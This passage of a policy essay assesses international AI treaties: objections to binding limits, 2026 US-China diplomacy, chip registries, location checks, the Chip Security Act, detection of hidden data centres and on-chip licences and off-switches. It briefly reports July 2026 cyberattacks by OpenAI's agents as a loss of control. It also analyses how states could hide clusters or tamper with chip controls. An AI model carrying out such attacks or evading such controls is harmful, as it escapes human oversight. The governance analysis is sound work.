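The danger varies across the proposals. A body that enforced a complete halt would have great coercive power but no advanced AI of its own. The Framework Convention proposes a joint international laboratory that alone could build the most powerful systems, which would give it much more power to abuse. Howard's objection is most convincing against such a laboratory, and it is a good reason to apply the limits to joint laboratories too, as Scholefield and colleagues do.

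Howard would rather regulate harmful uses and keep AI development open, so that defenders have the same tools as attackers. This openness would spread power more widely, but governments could not recall model weights once they were published.

### An uncertain danger

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that estimates of the risk of extinction by AI rest on personal judgement. There are no comparable past events from which to estimate the risk, as insurers do with car crashes, and no theory from which to calculate it, as astronomers do with asteroid impacts. They do not think governments should impose costly restrictions on the basis of such judgements.

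The judgements vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median among forecasters with strong records was 0.38%. At either figure, by the calculation above, a ten-year pause would not be justified even if it removed the risk entirely.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly. This would give governments time to respond to problems as they appear. As an alternative to binding limits, they favour resilience, meaning defences that work whoever has the technology, such as stronger cybersecurity. They argue that restricting access makes society more fragile, because everyone depends on a few suppliers and the restriction fails as soon as one capable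 model gets out.

After the July 2026 cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, loss of control over AI systems is no longer purely hypothetical, but this does not settle whether binding limits are needed. The attacks were far less serious than the disasters MIRI fears, and stronger computer security is a natural response to them.

If nobody can justify a 10% estimate of extinction risk, nobody can justify 0.1% either, so uncertainty is also a weak reason for confidence that the risk is low, and a treaty, unlike extinction, is reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that this reasoning would justify restricting almost any technology someone feared. Their objection is weakest against a conditional treaty, which would restrict development only after a model fails its tests, and strongest against the MIRI draft, which would impose large burdens immediately and has no end date.

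The four arguments are hard to reconcile. If AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a country that cheats gains little from a few months' lead, and a short delay causes few deaths. If AI could soon end ageing or decide which country dominates, it is powerful enough that the danger is harder to dismiss. Someone unsure which forecast is right can still give some weight to all four arguments, but no one can consistently accept all of them in full.

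### What Washington and Beijing say

The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI. Its statements about SI therefore cover ordinary AI, not only the systems the MIRI draft would prohibit.

The United States rejects international rules that would slow the AI industry. Trump has said that the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster. He calls AI "almost completely good" but says it needs watching. Not all American politicians agree with this position. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

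China's Foreign Ministry has also rejected calls to slow down, though it supports global governance in general terms. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in October that China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). That wording could cover anything from shared testing methods to a cap on training. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. This was Trump's account of China's view, and Xi's own public remarks were about human control.

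China objects more specifically to American limits on chip sales. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, called them "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" in November, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. A treaty that tracked chips and withheld them from non-members would use similar methods. Beijing would probably want the existing controls relaxed in return for joining, while Bessent wants them tightened.

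### The diplomatic record

The two governments have come closest to agreement on military uses of AI. In November 2024, Xi and then-President Joe Biden endorsed the principle that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes how two academics tried to build on that principle in September 2026. Both academics take part in a dialogue that the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019.

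Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would bar AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems on its own, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare networks. Jiang wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the phrase for very different practices. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas, and none of them would limit compute.

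The hotline addresses the danger that one country's automated defences could respond to suspicious activity, and the other could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate within minutes. But Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that Chinese officials would answer in time. They refused American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023, and she expects them to wait for their leaders to agree on a response, which could take days.

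Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 and 25 September. The White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

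On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI. He described it as "morally binding", but it has no legal force. In the one-page text, the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that nobody could prove a breach of such wording. Its author worked on the US government's binding security agreements with companies. The signatories use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. No Chinese company signed, and the accord does not oblige any company to stop a training run.

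On November 16th, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

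This goes beyond the 2024 principle, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is less definite. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included it. According to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*, neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. A commander who approved a machine's recommendation in a few seconds might satisfy it. Bessent said it had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries, in which the United States "must stay ahead".

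Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would contain or when negotiations would start. At the same press conference, he said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad and announced penalties for those that tried. This ban would rule out Plan A's arrangement for placing American data centres in third countries.

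None of these steps limits the size of a training run, requires a count of chips or lets an inspector into a data centre. Both countries could honour all of them and still train much larger models next year. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, but there are considerable practical obstacles to negotiating limits there, even apart from the disagreement over chips. China's Foreign Ministry already handles AI in the department responsible for nuclear arms control, whereas in Washington the subject is divided among the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies.

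## Whether every large group of chips can be found

None of the steps Trump and Xi have agreed on requires counting chips, but a halt, a cap or a hardwired pause would. Inspectors can track new chips from the factory, but chips sold in earlier years are harder to account for.

### Following a new chip

A chip registry is a record of each AI chip's identity, owner and location, which someone updates whenever the chip is sold or moved. Under the tracking that Koopmanschap and Barten propose, the record for a single chip might grow like this:

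| Step | Entry in the registry | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A factory prints the logic onto a silicon wafer | Wafer number and the chip's position on the wafer | Deliveries of blank wafers |
| A packaging plant joins logic and memory | Permanent serial number | Memory makers' delivery records |
| The plant tests the finished chip | Pass or fail, with a destruction date for failures | Inspectors who watch the destruction |
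| A manufacturer builds the chip into a server and sells it | Server number and buyer | Invoices, bank payments and customs records |
| A carrier delivers the server | Seal number, dispatch and arrival dates | Unbroken seal on arrival |
| The owner installs it | Building and rack | Inspectors' own reading of the serial number |
| The owner resells or scraps it | New owner and location, or proof of destruction | The buyer's entry, or the destroyed parts |

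Many of these entries duplicate a record that another company keeps for its own purposes, which makes the registry hard to falsify. Suppose each chip uses six stacks of memory. The memory makers report delivering 606,000 stacks to a packaging plant, and the plant reports 100,000 finished chips and 500 spoiled ones. Those chips account for 603,000 stacks. The other 3,000 could go into 500 more chips, so inspectors would want to see that the plant still has them.

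A gap of 500 chips would be trivial under a treaty with a cap of 10^27 FLOP, but under the MIRI draft it could supply a cluster about thirty times the size that anyone may keep unmonitored. A registry for such a low threshold would need almost perfect records of broken and scrapped chips.

Thieves could also take chips in transit. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that this gets easier as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, but they do not think tracking stops working at any particular cluster size. A secret chip factory is not a serious worry at present, because frontier chips are too complex and the factories that make them are too large. If much simpler chips became dangerous, a secret factory might be feasible, though it would still be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

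### Checking a location by signal delay

Inspectors cannot read serial numbers in every data centre every week. A chip could instead use the internet to prove roughly where it is. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the signed number, and the server times the exchange. Nobody can prepare an answer in advance because the number is random, and only a device with the key can answer for the chip.

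Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in southern China, about 2,000 km away, but it could be in Malaysia, much of Indonesia or Singapore itself. Cables do not run straight, and the equipment along the way adds delay, so a chip usually seems further away than it is, and a long round trip is poor evidence that it is far. Using more servers narrows the area, since the chip must be within the calculated distance of each one.

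The method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites from another outlet. That accuracy requires timing to within about a third of a millisecond. A circle with a radius of 32 km covers about twice the area of Greater London, so the check could show that a chip had not left the country but not that it was still in its monitored facility.

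The check also cannot locate a chip that is switched off or disconnected. If the registry were complete, inspectors would at least have a reason to visit the last recorded address of a chip that did not respond. The result depends on how well the chip protects its key, and Voltgrid News relays a warning that an opponent with enough money and skill could fake a chip's location.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking

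The closest thing to a working registry is developing under American export controls. The Chip Security Act, a May 2025 bill, is meant to stop legally exported advanced chips from ending up in China. It cleared committee on 26 March 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, sets out a later version, which he offered in June as an addition to the annual defence bill. The Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips, and it could choose among four kinds:

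1. Periodic audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be.
2. Periodic statements from an American company, or another that the department considers reliable, that it still has all its chips.
3. Location checks by signal delay, as described above.
4. Any other mechanism that shows with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a prohibited country.

The department could ask for different mechanisms from different regions and companies. It could also accept one kind of mechanism as enough, so some chips might never report their location and would appear in the records only because their owner vouched for them.

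Under the June text, the department would have 210 days after the bill becomes law to recommend mechanisms to Congress, 270 days to propose regulations, and one year to put them into force. It would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) mainly criticizes these timetables. The 2025 version of the bill allowed 180 days for the basic requirement. If the bill becomes law this month, basic tracking could start as late as December 2027 and stronger tracking as late as the end of 2030.

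Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, and an owner who knows the date can prepare for it. Rehman reports having no legal experience and not researching the post deeply, but both objections follow from the wording. Another provision seems to have weakened between March and June. The committee's version, as Rehman quotes it, required companies to tell the government when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was where it should be. In Huizenga's version, the regulations "may" include that duty. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, still described notification as mandatory in its summary of the bill, so only the final text will show which version survived.

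In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia apparently took a different view in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not answer a request to confirm it, so the claim rests on the memory of one of the bill's supporters.

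Nvidia's conduct has since made Foster's account more believable. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products" for government audits and already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Nvidia will also keep checking chips in person at customers' sites.

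TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on each server collects readings from the chips and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the software uses communication delays to judge whether a chip is at an authorised location. Chips from the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, can also prove their identity cryptographically. The previous generation, which includes the H100, works with the software but cannot do this.

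Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or which chips it covers. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the company has not disclosed any penalty for customers that do not comply. One hundred thousand chips are a tiny share of the world's stock. The announcement is good evidence that tracking is feasible for cooperative customers, which weakens the association's objection. But customers outside the United States have so far used the software by choice, so the announcement is not evidence that tracking would catch uncooperative ones.

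The bill is close to becoming law. The journalist Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reported that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include it in the defence package, and that his approval was the last it needed. As of 4 December, Congress had neither published nor passed the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

### What an anti-smuggling rule lacks

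The Act would help a future treaty in some ways. Manufacturers would learn how often tracking fails in ordinary use, and the Commerce Department could demand information from anyone who designs, makes, sells or ships a covered chip. The department could also keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip. Rehman thinks this record should be compulsory, partly because inspectors could use it to verify a treaty later. That seems right, since a list that began in 2027 would save inspectors from reconstructing years of sales after an agreement took effect.

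But Huizenga's text expressly excludes chips in the United States, where most of the compute sold since 2022 ended up, and the registry would also omit Chinese-made chips. China would hardly accept a registry that covered its imports but not its rival's data centres. The records would belong to one government, and other parties could not check them.

The Act also addresses a narrower question than a treaty would, which is whether a chip has reached a prohibited country. A treaty inspector needs to know whether the chip is in a monitored facility and what it is computing there. A chip in Malaysia could pass every location check while a customer elsewhere rented it for a prohibited training run. The text does not direct the department to require kill switches, or hardware changes for location checks, so the Act would provide evidence of a violation but would not stop it. Foster plans a stricter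 bill next year under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate.

Finally, the department could waive the whole requirement if it put American companies at a disadvantage and enough untracked foreign chips were on the market. Such a waiver is reasonable in a trade rule, but in a treaty it would let one party suspend its obligations because of competition that the treaty was supposed to restrain.

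### Tracing the existing stock

Most treaties would begin by asking owners to declare their chips, but declarations alone would not be enough. The example usually cited is Iraq, where inspectors before 1991 checked the declared sites and missed an undeclared nuclear programme.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown ones.

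Far fewer chips have a known location. Facilities in Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres house about 15% of the total, or roughly 3 million chips. The researchers found candidate sites in public sources and earlier research, then confirmed the details with building permits, company documents and satellite images. They looked only for the largest and most visible sites, so the low figure doesn't show that owners are hiding the other 85%. A government that could demand records would find many more sites.

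Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace most of the 4.5 million chips and leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is not very reassuring, because a million chips is about ten times what Fithian thinks GPT-6 Astra needed. It also holds only if every company that owns chips is honest about where they are. A government that wanted a secret programme could use chips from a well-known domestic company, and those would count among the 15.7 million.

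### Heat, power and the 10-megawatt limit

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat that it must remove, so the best way to spot one from above is by its cooling equipment. A data centre of 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, typically uses tall cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, which are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The chips fit in about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a row of them is unusual.

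The sign fades quickly at smaller sizes. The last column of the table assumes 40% utilisation, as before, and a run of nine months.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Largest run in nine months (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Industrial scale | 9 × 10^26 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant | 9 × 10^25 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units, as on a hospital or hotel | 9 × 10^24 |
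| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units, as on many shops and offices | 9 × 10^23 |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find undisguised facilities above 10 megawatts and may fail below that. Satellite detection would work fairly well for a treaty with a cap of 10^27 FLOP, since a site that could reach the cap in nine months would draw about 100 megawatts. It would not be enough for the MIRI draft, because a little over 100 chips could reach that draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP in nine months, and a site with 10,000 chips could reach it in three days. As algorithms improve, even smaller sites will need to be found.

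Electricity records provide a second signal. Most commercial buildings use more power by day than by night, while a data centre's use is high and almost constant. Smelters, paper mills, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines show the same pattern. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, which together can draw more than 10,000 megawatts. Constant use at 10 megawatts therefore narrows the search but does not prove that a site runs AI. The method also needs cooperation from the electricity company or good intelligence on the grid.

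The chance of finding a hidden data centre depends as much on how many innocent sites resemble it as on how strong its signal is. One estimate is that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts, though this is probably an undercount. Investigators could check each one. Above 0.1 megawatts there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, among millions of other buildings with similar equipment. If analysts screened a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, they would have 10,000 false leads to follow up.

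### How much evidence supports the limit

The 10-megawatt figure depends heavily on one test. Joshua Clymer built a classifier to recognise data centres and published the results in 2025. The classifier found every facility in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts).

Four misses are weak evidence. By the usual 95% standard, they are consistent with a classifier that can find about half of all small sites. The test also included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so it cannot show where in that range detection starts to fail. The perfect score above 10 megawatts is uncertain too. If a sample contained 30 large sites and the classifier found them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 10%.

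The cooling evidence gives an independent reason to expect a change near 10 megawatts, but Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single piece of open research. Smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods.

The figure is much less certain if a state deliberately hides the facility, because the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to disguise it. A state breaking a treaty would have every reason to do so, would know which signs inspectors look for, and could spend heavily on suppressing them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they cannot rule out hidden facilities of between 10,000 and 100,000, and they call the subject under-investigated. *AI 2040*, by contrast, assumes that governments could declare about 99% of the relevant compute,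 which may be true of governments that want to comply.

### Combining weak sources

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods and sorts them by whose cooperation they need. A country can use five of them on its own: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need the host's permission. Location tracking and automatic reporting by chips need agreements that include the chipmakers.

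Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising because the heat from chips is difficult to mask. This view is more optimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten's account of small sites, but both groups agree that no single method is enough. Wasil and colleagues also list a way to evade each of the five methods.

Customs data and bank records can reveal a site that looks ordinary from above. If a region imports many more AI chips than its declared data centres need, inspectors have a reason to ask where the rest went. Banks already report suspicious payments, and in one American case such a report uncovered an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. These sources work best for chips that cross borders and would reveal much less about a state that made its own chips and paid for them from a secret budget.

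People who work at a site know things that satellites can't see. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants between 10% and 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and three of them shared $83 million after exposing misuse of customers' funds at Merrill Lynch. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost about $300 million, so a reward of 10% of their value would be $30 million, which might tempt an engineer. But an engineer whose own government ran the site would risk prison or worse, and might have no safe way to contact an inspector. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, which would give every employee a chance to speak without having to arrange a meeting.

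Several weak sources can add up to a strong one. If three independent sources each have a 40% chance of finding a site, then:

chance that at least one finds it = 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 78%

In the simple model of cheating described earlier, a state that placed moderate value on a secret lead would not cheat if its rival's detection rate was above 50%. Three such sources would therefore deter it. If the state valued the lead much more, its rival would need a detection rate of about 92%, which would take five sources.

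The calculation depends on the assumption that the sources are independent. Satellite images and power records measure different things, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, but one competent secrecy programme would make every source less effective. Suppose a state hides its site well half the time, so that each source has only a 10% chance of finding it, and badly the other half, when each has a 70% chance. Each source still has an average chance of 40%, but the three together find the site 62% of the time instead of 78%.

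Detection also has to come before the training run ends. A 78% chance of detection over a year is about 12% in any one month, and 10,000 H100s need 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. If the site already existed when the treaty began, its owner would probably finish such a run before anyone noticed. A new site would be easier to detect, because construction takes much longer than the run and involves many more people.

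A hit from any of these sources only raises a suspicion, and inspectors still have to visit the site to check it. Sensors that detect vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions can help to confirm what a building contains, even if it is underground, but they have to be nearby. Under the MIRI draft, the host country could veto such a visit.

### What evidence would settle the question

Better records could replace much of the guesswork about existing chips. Suppose manufacturers gave inspectors the serial numbers of all 20.2 million chips, and the inspectors picked some at random and asked the owners to produce them. If every chip in the sample turned up, the inspectors could be 95% confident that:

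share of chips missing < 3 ÷ number of chips checked

By checking a sample of 6,000 chips, inspectors could show that no more than about 10,000 were missing worldwide, roughly the number at which satellites become useful. To rule out a missing group of sixteen, they would have to check more than three million. The main difficulty is that some chips have failed and gone to a recycler without anyone recording it, and inspectors could not tell these from hidden ones. If 1% of the stock disappeared this way, 200,000 chips would be in doubt. A trial with a few large cloud companies would show how common such losses are and would not need a treaty.

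Searches for hidden sites need a harder test than Clymer's. It would include dozens of AI facilities between 1 and 100 megawatts, some run by operators trying to hide them, and the searchers would not know how many sites there were. They would report false alarms as well as finds. A cap of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP would have a sound basis if the searchers found nearly all the disguised sites above 10 megawatts. If they missed several sites with 100,000 chips, even the most permissive treaties would depend mainly on records and informants.

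Building large data centres just to hide them would be very expensive, but some governments already run secret ones. An ally could try to find these using only the sources it would have against a rival. Both governments would probably classify the results, so the public might learn only that the governments had become more or less willing to sign a treaty.

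## Whether controls inside chips can be trusted

Even a complete census would only show inspectors where the world's AI chips are. Controls built into the chips could also record or restrict how owners use the chips, or disable them if an owner broke the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that five would limit the links between chips, four include kill switches and three include licences that expire.

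| Control | How it works | What a treaty could enforce with it |
|---|---|---|
| Metering | Counts the chip's operations or running time | A limit on declared compute |
| Expiring licence | Stops the chip unless a regulator renews its permission | Loss of permission for a particular owner or site |
| Limit on links | Slows the exchange of data between groups of chips | A ceiling on the size of cluster that is useful for training |
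| Embedded off-switch | Repeats the licence check in thousands of places on the chip | The same as a licence, against owners who tamper |
| Programmable guarantee | Adds a second processor that reports on the work or blocks it | Detailed rules, such as a cap on training FLOP |

Much of the underlying technology already exists in commercial products. According to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, iPhones use on-chip checks to block unauthorised apps, and Google uses them to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. The H100 also has counters that track its operations. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that its designers intended them for debugging, and the counts would be weak evidence if the chip's owner wanted to falsify them.

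### One cycle of an expiring licence

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple licence that a manufacturer could add by updating a chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it. The regulator signs each licence with a secret key. The chip holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot produce them.

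Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. At 1.7 billion ticks per second, it would last about a week. A renewal would then go as follows:

1. The chip's meter counts down with each tick. At zero, the chip stops and searches its memory for an unused licence.
2. If it finds none, it displays a request and does no further work. The owner sends the chip's identity number to the regulator, by email if the chip is offline.
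3. The regulator confirms that the owner still has permission and signs a licence containing the chip's number, a new licence number and an allowance.
4. The chip checks the signature and the allowance. It also checks that the licence is for this chip and has a higher number than any it has used before.
5. If everything is in order, the chip records the licence number so that nobody can use it again, adds the allowance to its meter and resumes work. Otherwise it stays off.

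The licence has to expire because the owner controls which messages reach the chip. An owner could block an order to stop by disconnecting the chip, but could not forge permission to continue. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) therefore consider an expiring licence the only reliable remote off-switch.

A network failure or a slow regulator could interrupt legitimate work if licences are short, but longer licences give a violator more time. If 100,000 H100s had just received week-long licences, they could complete about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP before the licences expired, or 24 times the normal cap in the MIRI draft. Owners could also stockpile licences, so Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old ones before they issue more.

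This meter measures running time and cannot distinguish training from inference. The licence therefore enforces a decision that the regulator has made on other evidence. The licence would be particularly useful for what *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) calls the "missing chips problem". A government might claim to have lost 10,000 chips but secretly keep them running. If the regulator could show that it had stopped renewing their licences, other countries would have less reason to worry about whether the claim was true.

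### Slow links between groups of chips

Limiting the speed of links between chips could hinder training without anyone having to examine what the chips are computing. One proposal, which came out of a US Commerce Department request for comments, would allow fast links within an approved group of chips, called a pod, but keep links outside the pod below 1 gigabyte per second.

Suppose each pod contains 32 H100s, enough to train the model with 100 billion weights described earlier, and a developer uses 100 pods. If the pods together process 4 million tokens at each step, the computation takes about 2 seconds. Each pod then has about 200 GB of corrections to share. If the limit applies to the pod as a whole, sharing them takes at least 200 seconds, and training runs about a hundred times slower. A pod that serves customers mostly sends text, and even 10,000 words per second would use less than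 a ten-thousandth of the permitted bandwidth.

The distinction is less clear when pods share their corrections less often. In a training run called INTELLECT-1, the sites did so only every 38 minutes. At that interval, the 200-second exchange would take up 8% of the time. Start-ups have used such methods to train models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but it is unclear whether the methods can keep up with frontier training.

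Pod size creates a similar problem. A pod must be large enough to run the biggest permitted model, but a large pod can also do substantial training on its own. Thirty-two H100s could reach 10^23 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit on post-training, in about three months. Pods would also need to exchange little data during post-training in which the model mostly generates attempts at problems.

A stricter limit on link speed would hinder more training, but it would also slow scientific simulations that depend on fast links. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published analysis of what limit would stop frontier training while allowing these simulations. Until such an analysis exists, a treaty could use slow links to delay a violator but should not depend on them.

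### Off-switches and programmable rules

If a chip checks its licence in only one place, an owner who disables that check has an unrestricted chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes adding thousands of independent checks. Each would block a small but essential operation, such as an addition or the routing of data, unless the chip had a fresh licence. Since a few faulty parts can spoil a whole computation, an owner would have to defeat most of the checks without damaging the circuits around them.

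Ten thousand checks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of a chip the size of an H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests that 40,000 transistors would probably be too few once designers had added protection against physical attacks. Even if each check needed ten times as many, the checks would take up only about 5% of the chip, so space is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

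Programmable guarantees would allow more detailed rules. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that all data entering or leaving must pass through. Trying to open the enclosure would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. The second processor would keep signed records of the chip's work and combine them with records from other chips. For example, if three clusters contributed 2, 3 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP to a model, the combined record could show a total below 10^25 FLOP without revealing the individual figures.

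The same processor could block any work that would take a model over a cap. Governments could change the cap by signing a software update, which would suit a treaty whose thresholds have to fall as algorithms improve. The processor could also require regular updates, perhaps every three months, and stop the chip if the owner did not install them.

The processor could not enforce some rules, because it can examine a computation but not its purpose. A search for software flaws, for example, looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. The processor also could not monitor further training if a developer were able to move a model's weights to ordinary chips. Neither the embedded off-switch nor the programmable guarantee has yet been built and tested against physical attack.

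### When the owner is a state

Manufacturers do not usually design the security features of commercial chips to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. Under a treaty, the attacker could be a government with its own laboratories, and it might have supervised the chip's manufacture.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* distinguishes three levels of adversary. A company trying to avoid fees or reporting would mostly tamper with software or disguise its work, and existing protections can largely deal with that. A well-funded group outside government might attack selected chips physically, so the controls should make evasion cost more than compliance. States can alter individual chips in specialist laboratories or plant a flaw during production, so the paper recommends making chips tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves a trace for inspectors to find.

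CNAS agrees that tamper-evidence could be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware. This lower standard is reasonable for treaties concerned with very large clusters, because even a state would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one. Petrie likewise designed his off-switch to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. The standard is less suitable for the MIRI draft, which would monitor any group of more than sixteen chips, because a state laboratory could plausibly alter that many.

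Inspectors also have to arrive before a training run finishes. If they find a broken seal afterwards, they can prove that the owner cheated, but the model already exists. The time between visits therefore has to be shorter than the time the cluster needs to reach the cap. With 100,000 H100s and a cap of 10^27 FLOP, inspectors could wait up to 290 days, but with 10,000 H100s and the MIRI draft's cap, they would have to return every three days. At that point they might as well stay on site or install cameras, which removes much of the reason for having controls in the chips.

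A flaw planted during production is more dangerous because it could affect a whole batch. Aarne and Petrie would have representatives of the rival blocs watch the factories and test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, against the approved design. If inspectors test a share p of all devices and n of them are compromised, then:

chance of testing at least one compromised device = 1 − (1 − p)^n

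If inspectors test a random 0.1% of all devices, the chance that they test at least one compromised device is 1.6% when 16 are compromised, 63% when 1,000 are, and almost 100% when 10,000 are. To raise the chance to 95% when 16 are compromised, they would have to test about 17% of all devices. They would also have to recognise the flaw. As a further precaution, Aarne and Petrie propose distributing devices to buyers at random, so that a state could not arrange to receive the compromised batch.

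### Years of research and replacement

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, rates twenty mechanisms by how close they are to use:

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, location checks by software |
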